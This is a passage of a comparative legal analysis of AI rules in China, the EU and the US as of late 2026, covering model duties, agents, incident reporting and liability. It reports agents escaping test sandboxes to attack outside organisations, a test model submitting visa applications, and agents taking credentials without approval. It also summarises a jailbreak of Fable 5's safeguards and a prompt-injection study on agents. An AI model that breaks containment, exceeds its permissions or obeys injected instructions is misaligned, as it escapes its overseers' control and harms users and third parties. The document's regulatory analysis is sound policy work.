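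The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The article describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

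### How far the Act reaches agents

The original Act does not mention AI agents, but they fit its definition of an AI system, which covers systems that work with varying degrees of autonomy and can influence "physical or virtual environments". The July amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that governments use to record what outside assessors are competent to test, but the code creates no duties for anyone who makes or uses an agent.

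In guidance available in spring 2026, the European Commission called its thinking on agents "only preliminary". It said the AI Office was monitoring agents and had invited bids for work on evaluating their safety. Prabhakar and colleagues note that existing policies often do not deal directly with the questions agents raise about authority, monitoring and intervention. The AI Act does deal with these questions for high-risk systems, in its rules on logging and human oversight, but few agents are high-risk.

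An agent is high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use, such as recruitment, lending, education or policing, or as a safety component of certain regulated products. This test works well for the Danish recruitment agent but less well for a general office assistant that can read email, search files and send messages, because its provider did not intend it for any particular use. If a manager tells the assistant to fill a vacancy and it starts ranking applicants, it is doing a high-risk job it wasn't designed for.

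Under Article 25 of the Act, an employer that changes the intended purpose of a general assistant so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. This is clear enough when the employer sets up the assistant to screen candidates, but if the assistant chose that method itself, it is uncertain whether the employer changed its purpose.

Responsibility for an agent built on someone else's model is divided up as follows:

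| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, if it supplies the model | Model provider | Documentation; a written agreement on the help it will give; systemic-risk duties if they apply |
| The Danish firm | Provider of the agent | The seven steps above |
| The employer | Deployer | Oversight, logs, notice to applicants |

The Danish authorities would supervise the agent, and the AI Office would supervise the model. If OpenAI built the recruitment agent itself, the AI Office would normally supervise both. The amendment strengthened this division by allowing fines for a supplier that withholds help it is required to give.

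When an employer turns a general AI assistant into a high-risk system, the assistant's maker must hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and allow testing. However, the maker has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and makers of general assistants have a strong incentive to include it. The employer would then have all the duties of a provider but much less information.

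A firm that retrains a model can become a model provider too. Commission guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing power used for the original training. Few firms that adapt a large model use close to that much, so a company that removed a model's safeguards with little computing power would usually not take on a provider's duties.

### Tests that escape the laboratory

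In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Yicai.

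Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market.

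The text of the Act supports two replies. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the escape involved a real company, Hugging Face. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an escape. The second, stronger reply is that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce the risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Development happens largely before release, so this duty would mean little if the exclusion covered that whole stage.

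The AI Office seems to take the broader view. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The office asked, for example, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. No court has ruled on the point, and the answer probably depends on the model. The research exemption does not protect the company if the model was already on sale. If the company plans to release it, Article 55 gives the office a fair argument.

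The office's case is weakest against a model that a company never intends to sell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. Its preamble also exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could therefore run agents on its best unreleased model for months, perhaps to speed up its own research, with few clear duties under the Act. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but these limits make it doubtful that this power applies generally.

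### Other exclusions

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them (Article 2(3)). An army's targeting software is therefore exempt, but the Act applies if a police force uses the same software for ordinary law enforcement, where many uses are high-risk. The EU goes further than China in regulating the police, since China's three data laws leave it to police forces' superiors to discipline them.

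Free and open-source systems are also exempt unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the disclosure rules. The open-source agent OpenClaw would therefore mostly fall outside the Act, and so would a private person running it at home.

The AI Act regulates commercial agents for shopping, travel or office work only lightly. Their providers must meet the disclosure and marking duties of Article 50, but the Act does not require ordinary agents to have narrow permissions, a spending limit or a pause before irreversible actions. The duties on the underlying model help only indirectly. A model provider can make its model harder to hijack, but another company decides whether the agent gets a customer's bank details. Data protection law and, from December 2026, the new product liability rules cover part of the harm agents cause. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December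 2027, will require security by design for software that customers install.

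## The US regime in December 2026

The United States has no general AI statute. Congress has passed a few narrow laws that touch AI, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, under which platforms must remove intimate images published without a person's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. But no federal statute requires a company to test a model before release or to report an accident with one. President Biden's 2023 order would have made developers report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Four other kinds of measure fill part of the space:

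| Measure | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | The June 2026 order on frontier models, the most capable ones | Federal agencies |
| Agencies' existing powers | Consumer protection, export controls | Companies, within the limits of older statutes |
| Government purchasing | Terms for chatbots that agencies buy | Suppliers that want the contract |
| State laws | SB 53, the RAISE Act, Colorado's law on automated decisions | Companies that come within the state's reach |

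### Older powers and government contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. In 2025 it ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that the product could replace a human lawyer. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It has also become more lenient. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, citing the administration's AI policy.

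Civil rights law applies to hiring software as well as to managers. In April 2025, however, Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal results without proof of intent. Evidence of bias in software usually takes this form, so people the software rejects now depend more on private lawsuits and state regulators.

The federal government sets rules for the AI it uses and buys. Since 2025 the White House budget office has required agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it, with exceptions for national security. A July 2025 executive order also requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. China regulates the politics of every chatbot open to the public, whereas an American company that rejects the federal terms can still sell to other customers.

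### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was good enough at finding software flaws to help criminals attack important networks. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure that a developer can choose to follow:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, sets a threshold using classified tests of hacking ability. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
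2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

In the text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so officials could see it well before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

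The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Under section 3(c) of the order, the procedure cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval. A separate section tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. That section creates no new crime, and the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, so it would be hard to prosecute a case in which an agent broke into a system without anyone intending it to.

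### Two restricted releases

The government restricted two companies' releases within a month of the order, both times outside the voluntary procedure, which was not yet ready. OpenAI had said in the order's first week that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. On 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had switched both models off for everyone because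 it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

The government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, also said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

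Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. On 26 June officials let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing.

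On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. It did so in response to a request, not an order, and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The government can stop a release in practice, and it did, but it has no published test for when to do so. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bipartisan bill on AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear technical criteria. The CAC's approval of chatbots in China has a similar weakness because it goes beyond the written rules, though Chinese companies know most of the test they have to pass.

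### An unpublished framework and a "morally binding" accord

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of hacking tests would help attackers and let companies train their models for the tests. That reason doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, such as who decides, by when, and how a company can object.

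In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

At the end of that month, six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls covering what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no enforcement mechanism.

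In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. One of its vice chairs is building a system through which laboratories would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

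The first deadlines came in December. By the end of the month each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that missed every deadline would break no law, but one that falsely told the public it had an auditor might be guilty of deception under the FTC's rules.

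### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two states have enacted binding duties for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, and the legislature then rewrote it to follow California's law closely.

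| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Largely the same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
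| Use inside the company | The framework must cover it; regular risk summaries go to the state | Largely the same |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; an anonymous channel at large developers | No special protection |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. DeepSeek's V3 would have needed more than thirty times as much training computation to reach it. Developers above the threshold but below $500 million in revenue still have to publish a basic report on each model, but the law's fines apply only to developers above that revenue level.

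Both laws address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A company's framework must explain how the company measures these risks, at what point it acts on them, how it protects its model weights and whether outsiders check its work.

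The state does not judge whether a framework is strict enough, but it can fine a company for not publishing one, for making false statements about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that the law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break. The first version of the RAISE Act went further by banning the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewrite removed that ban.

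SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI would have to report the case only if the model had deceived the company to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not have to report the year's best-known AI accident to California. A class action over the break-in relies on the state's computer crime law instead.

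SB 53 is clearer than Chinese or EU law on models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must also send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't give the office power to inspect the model.

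The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In New York, all of a laboratory's employees depend on the state's general labour law.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI decisions in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and called for risk programmes and impact assessments. After companies objected, legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a much lighter one, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

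The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. If a landlord uses a program to screen tenants, it would work like this:

1. The program's maker gives the landlord documentation on its intended uses, training data and known limits.
2. The landlord tells applicants that it uses such a program.
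3. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the program's part in it in plain language.
4. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask a person to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

Only the state attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, and a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, with fines of up to $20,000. The rights resemble those in Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, though Colorado's are more specific about timing. The main loss is the duty to prevent discrimination. A rejected tenant will learn that a program was involved, but nobody has to check whether it rejects one ethnic group more often than another. Ordinary discrimination law still applies if someone can show discrimination.

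California's privacy agency has finalized similar rules on automated decisions, which also start to apply in January 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates. Other state laws, such as the companion chatbot laws in California and New York, each cover a single type of product.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state AI laws by statute and has tried several times. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

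Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, and asked for a draft federal law to replace them. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety and on states' own purchasing. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the plan depends on the courts, the threat to withhold money, and Congress.

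The Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI had brought against Colorado's 2024 law. Colorado replaced that law before it took effect, so the case is weak evidence of how courts would treat SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill would create a federal AI framework and temporarily suspend certain state laws. By the end of September Congress was at an impasse. Duball reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said technical progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete, and that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. No pre-emption law appears to have passed by early December, so the state laws stand.

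### Standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of the federal work on agents. CAISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, also tested Fable 5's safeguards. In January 2025 it published a study of prompt injection against an agent that was built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and handled simulated email, banking and travel tasks. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks the researchers wrote for this agent succeeded 81% of the time. A company that tests its agent only against published attacks can therefore badly overrate the agent's safety.

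In January 2026 CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative covers support for industry-written standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on agents' security and identity. That month NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how organisations could identify an agent and limit what it may do, which is close to the identity system that Chinese agencies are exploring. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls for single agents and groups of them.

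None of this binds a private company, and NIST has no power to fine anyone. Its documents can still gain some force through other rules. Federal agencies must protect their information systems with controls from NIST's catalogue, and they pass many of these on to contractors. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national standards into account. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it has followed NIST's risk framework. Chinese regulators use recommended standards more directly, because a company seeking approval for a chatbot has to show them its test results. An American company does not have to show a regulator such results before releasing an agent, so it may not encounter the standard until someone harmed by the agent takes legal action.

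## The same AI agent under Chinese, EU and US rules

Suppose a company sells a phone with a built-in assistant that reads the owner's messages, books travel and pays for it. Another firm supplies the assistant's model. The owner has agreed once that the assistant may pay for her trips. She asks for a train ticket. To compare prices, the assistant installs an extension, a small add-on program that a stranger wrote. The extension copies her messages and identity number to an outside server. It also directs the assistant to a fake payment page, where the assistant pays 3,000 yuan (about $420) to a fraudster. This happens in December 2026, in China, the EU or the United States.

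### Before the phone goes on sale

China requires the most checks of the three. The supplier must have put its model through the CAC's filing test, and the phone maker must at least register the assistant. Both steps concern what the assistant writes and don't cover the payments it makes.

A notice the MIIT issued on 6 November 2026 comes closer to the problem. It applies to phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents, and Xinhua reports that it covers an agent's use of permissions, its data security and how it carries out tasks. According to National Business Daily, these devices must pass an agent compatibility check, a fraud-risk assessment and a test of their defences against fraud during network access testing. Each agent should also have a unique identity code.

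A notice cannot create penalties, but a State Council regulation already forbids the sale of phones without a network access licence, and the notice sets out what the ministry will test before granting one. Phone makers therefore have little choice but to comply, which makes the notice the nearest thing China has to a binding rule on agents that act. It fills part of the gap that the 2026 agent opinions left.

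In the EU, no authority has to approve the assistant. The AI Act puts duties on the model's supplier, but an ordinary travel assistant is not high-risk, so its maker mainly has to tell users that it is AI. The phone falls under an older law on radio equipment, which since August 2025 has required internet-connected devices to protect personal data and has required fraud safeguards on those that can transfer money. The phone's maker usually checks compliance itself.

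The US Federal Communications Commission authorises phones, but its tests cover radio emissions, not what an assistant does. California requires the largest model developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks, which do not include the theft of a train fare. The federal review of new models is voluntary and covers only their hacking ability.

None of the three jurisdictions clearly requires anyone to vet the extension. Point 9 of China's agent opinions, in Geopolitechs' translation, calls for stronger security management of "extension tools" and for early warnings about agents' supply chains, but that is guidance. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to check the components they build into a product, but this probably does not cover an add-on that the assistant finds for itself after the sale.

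### Limits while it works

The MIIT notice also applies after the phone is sold. According to People's Daily Online, app developers are to declare by electronic signature whether agents may operate their apps, and an agent may not force access to an app whose developer has not agreed. This would largely settle the dispute over ByteDance's phone assistant and WeChat in favour of app developers. A maker that updates an agent remotely must submit a plan and then a report to the ministry, and wait for an expert review before offering the update to users. After a major change, the device must be tested again.

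These limits would probably not have stopped the extension. It is neither an update from the maker nor another company's app, and the assistant added it without asking either of them.

Payment law had a better chance of stopping the transfer. EU law normally requires two independent proofs of identity for a remote payment, such as a fingerprint and possession of the phone, and ties the approval to one amount and one payee. The assistant would have had to stop and show the owner whom it was about to pay. Exceptions cover payments up to €30, payees she has already approved and some payments the bank judges low-risk. In China, payment companies must let customers check the payee and the amount before a payment goes through. If they verify only one factor, such as a password, a customer can spend at most 1,000 yuan a day from the account balance. US federal law has no general equivalent for consumer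 payments.

No Chinese, EU or US AI rule requires a shopping assistant to pause before an irreversible act, but payment rules in Europe and China already require a pause for many payments. Legislators wrote those rules with human payers in mind, however. An assistant that has its owner's password and can read the codes she receives by text message may be able to approve its own payment.

China in particular has plenty of voluntary guidance on the same point. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu and other companies signed an agreement on personal information in agents. In November, 20 organisations led by the MIIT's research institute, CAICT, released a broader convention on trust, security, user protection and connections between agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026)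 lists Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among them. A phone maker that signed both agreements and let its assistant install anything would breach them, but might not break any law.

### The leak and the lost money

All three regimes can require someone to report the leak. Chinese law obliges a company that handles personal information to notify the authorities and the people affected at once, however small the leak, though it need not tell the individuals if it has effectively prevented harm. In the EU the company has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell the owner if the risk to her is high. Since September 2026 EU manufacturers have had 24 hours to give a first warning when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Every American state has a law on data breaches, but most cover only listed kinds of data.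 A name with a driver's licence number would qualify almost everywhere, but private messages mostly would not.

These duties apply only if the phone maker is the company that handles the data. If the messages stayed on the phone until the extension took them, the maker can argue that it never had them.

Nobody has to report the wrong payment as a failure of the assistant. The EU requires reports of serious AI incidents only for high-risk systems and the most capable models, and California only for catastrophic risks. There may also be little record of what happened. On 6 November, the China Industrial Internet Research Institute warned of agents that find and use more powerful credentials without asking the user and leave no approval record, People's Daily Online reports.

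Who bears the 3,000 yuan depends first on whether the owner authorised the payment:

- China's E-Commerce Law makes the payment company bear an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the user was at fault.
- EU banks must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent.
- A US bank customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two business days loses at most $50. The law does not protect her, however, if she gave the means of access to the person who made the transfer and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

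The owner agreed that the assistant could pay for trips, but not that it could pay a fraudster. A bank could argue that by authorising the assistant she authorised its payments, while she could argue that she authorised only the purchase of a ticket. None of the three laws clearly settles which argument is right when software chooses the payee itself. This is the most important open question in the example because it decides whether she gets her money back in days or has to sue.

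If she sues the phone maker in China, she must prove fault unless the court treats the assistant as part of the phone, a physical product. If she has to prove fault, an official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's opinion helps her. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the commentary states that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. Article 3 of the opinion leaves this point open. The EU's new product liability rules exclude purely financial loss, so they would not help her recover the fare, but she could claim compensation for the leak under data protection law. American courts also often refuse product liability claims for purely financial loss, and many companies' terms of use send disputes to private arbitration.

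The leak carries the heaviest possible fines in both China and the EU, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover in China and €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover in the EU. The United States has no federal equivalent. Californians can sue over some leaks for roughly $100 to $800 each if the company's security was unreasonable, so total damages could be large if the same extension reached a million phones.

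### The results side by side

Prabhakar and colleagues record legal force separately when they compare countries, because a detailed recommendation can describe the same conduct as an enforceable duty. Commentators often confuse the two. For example, Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, describes TC260's safety framework as mandating content and data controls, although the framework is not binding.

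| | China | EU | US | Gap in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale: binding | CAC test of the model's answers; MIIT test of the phone and its agent | Phone security rules, usually self-checked; duties on the model's supplier | Safety frameworks from the largest model developers | Nobody clearly has to vet the extension |
| Before sale: guidance | TC260's framework; security grades for assistants | Code of practice for models | NIST's risk framework; federal review of models | |
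| In use: binding | Apps must consent; review of agent updates; payment checks | Payment checks | Nothing specific to the assistant | No AI rule sets a spending limit |
| In use: guidance | Three classes of decision; industry pacts | Preliminary thinking on agents | Early work on agents' identity | |
| Reporting: binding | Data leak, at once | Data leak, 72 hours; exploited flaw, 24 hours | Data leak, if state law lists the data | No duty to report the wrong payment as an AI failure |
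| Lost money: binding | Payment company pays if unauthorised | Bank pays if unauthorised | Bank pays if unauthorised | Unclear whether one general permission authorises every payment |
| Largest fine | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | €20 million or 4% of turnover | No general federal fine | |

Of the three, the United States has the fewest rules that apply before the agent is sold and while it is in use. The three differ much less in how they treat the lost money, because all of them rely on payment laws that predate AI agents.

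### Inside the company, and on a home computer

If the phone maker never sold the assistant and used it only to book its own employees' trips, the CAC's test and the MIIT notice would no longer apply in China. An expert ethics review would be unlikely for a travel assistant. The EU's AI Act would still cover a system that a company builds for its own use, but it would impose almost no duties here because a travel assistant is not high-risk. The company would bear the loss of the fare itself, since American protection for bank transfers covers consumers and the EU lets banks and business customers agree on weaker rules. Employees whose data leaked would keep their rights under Chinese and EU privacy law, and in a few American states, including California.

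California's duties on internal use would not help much either, because they concern catastrophes rather than an agent secretly collecting passwords across a company.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) explains why an internal agent can go wrong even if someone approved every permission. Each step may be allowed while the steps together produce a result that nobody approved. For example, an assistant may need to read messages to find a travel date and use the internet to find a train. With both permissions, it can also send the messages to a stranger. The paper reports that software accounts outnumber human accounts in companies by more than 80 to 1, and it finds no framework in the three jurisdictions that covers the whole problem.

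In another version, the owner downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home with free agent software. China's rules on generative AI apply to providers, and this case has none. The MIIT's licence test doesn't apply either, because it covers only devices with an agent already installed. The EU exempts her as a private user and usually exempts the volunteer who wrote the software. No American AI law applies to her either. The EU and California regulate the developer of the weights if it is large enough, but that company does not control which extensions her agent installs.

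The bank is the only regulated company still involved, and its duties do not depend on who made the agent. But the customer has probably given the agent her password, which is the most likely reason for her to be refused a refund. It could count as user fault in China, gross negligence in the EU, or a transfer by someone with her permission in the United States.

### When the state uses AI

The example leaves out the state, the user with the most power over other people. The Chinese state wants to be a large customer for the technology it regulates. The agent opinions promote agents for courts, policing and government approvals, and Geopolitechs also lists public opinion guidance and "emotional intervention systems" among the planned uses.

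Facial recognition is the best case for comparing the three systems, because each has had to decide what the police may do with it. China's measures, which the CAC issued with the police ministry, took effect on 1 June 2025 and are fairly strict on companies. A business must have a specific purpose and a real need for the technology, and if it relies on consent, that consent must be separate. It may not make face scans the only way to verify someone if another method would work, so a gym that admits members only by face scan would have to offer an alternative such as a card. It must also file with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. Nobody may put the devices in hotel rooms, public changing rooms or toilets.

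The exceptions mostly favour the state. Facial recognition cameras may operate in public places where public security requires them and clear signs are posted. Consent is unnecessary where a law or State Council regulation says so, which covers police work within statutory duties. The ban on making face scans the only way to verify identity does not apply where other state rules provide otherwise, and the measures do not cover research or algorithm training. They neither list the crimes for which police may search a crowd nor require a judge's approval.

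Since February 2025, the EU has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for victims of certain crimes and missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A national law must permit it, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, or be asked within 24 hours in an emergency. These rules are much stricter than China's but have two large gaps. National security agencies are exempt, and the special duties for searching recorded footage do not apply until December 2027. Until then, police could film a protest and identify the crowd the next day, limited only by data protection and national law. Each member state also decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so the EU may be no harder on them than China is.

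The United States has no federal statute on police use of facial recognition. Some states and cities restrict it, and San Francisco banned its own agencies from using it in 2019. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested after a false match, and agreed that police would no longer make arrests based on a match alone. Since 2025 federal immigration officers have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the street. American police also buy searches from Clearview AI, which built its database by collecting billions of photographs from the internet, a method the EU's AI Act bans.

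### Courts, regulators and what the public learns

An American victim like Williams can at least sue a police force before an independent judge and publish the result. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A company or citizen can sue an agency over a decision, but a court cannot strike down a departmental rule, and the CAC is itself partly a Party body. The government may also hope to make money from the companies it regulates. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups.

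Some European and American regulators also lack independence. EU law guarantees the independence of data protection authorities, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the industry. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. In the United States, Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025, and the White House restricted two companies' models in June 2026 without a published test.

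The public learns different things in each system. The CAC publishes approvals and campaign totals but seldom a full decision. European data protection authorities publish many of their fines with reasons, though the contents of the AI Office's first requests to companies are confidential. American lawsuits put internal documents on the record. If the same extension had robbed a thousand people, the phone owner would have a fair chance of finding the other victims through an American class action, but in China she would depend on the press or on officials choosing to announce the thefts.

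Drawing on policy documents and case studies, Al-Maamari (2025) similarly concludes in *Between Innovation and Oversight* that China's central directives allow fast, large-scale action but limit transparency and outside oversight. The paper came out before China's facial recognition measures, which do not change that conclusion.

### Whose rules are stronger

Many Chinese commentators hold that China is stricter because officials check a product before people can use it. Zhu Keli, founding head of the Guoyan New Economy Research Institute, told People's Daily Online that the MIIT notice may slightly raise costs at first but will remove shoddy and unsafe products. Li Yanzheng argued in Shanghai Securities News that agents are far from reliable in open environments, so without a minimum standard at the licensing stage the risks pass straight to users. There is good reason to check products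 first, because buyers cannot judge what an assistant will do with their passwords, and fining a company after a leak does not make their messages private again.

The example partly supports them. Of the three phones, only the Chinese one has an assistant that someone other than the maker must check. But the fault was in an extension that did not exist when the phone was tested. The ministry's test would help if it exposed agents to hostile extensions, but the published accounts of the notice do not mention this. The CAC's test, the better-known Chinese requirement, does not help here. China is therefore stricter about who may sell such a phone, but not clearly stricter about what the assistant may do after the sale.

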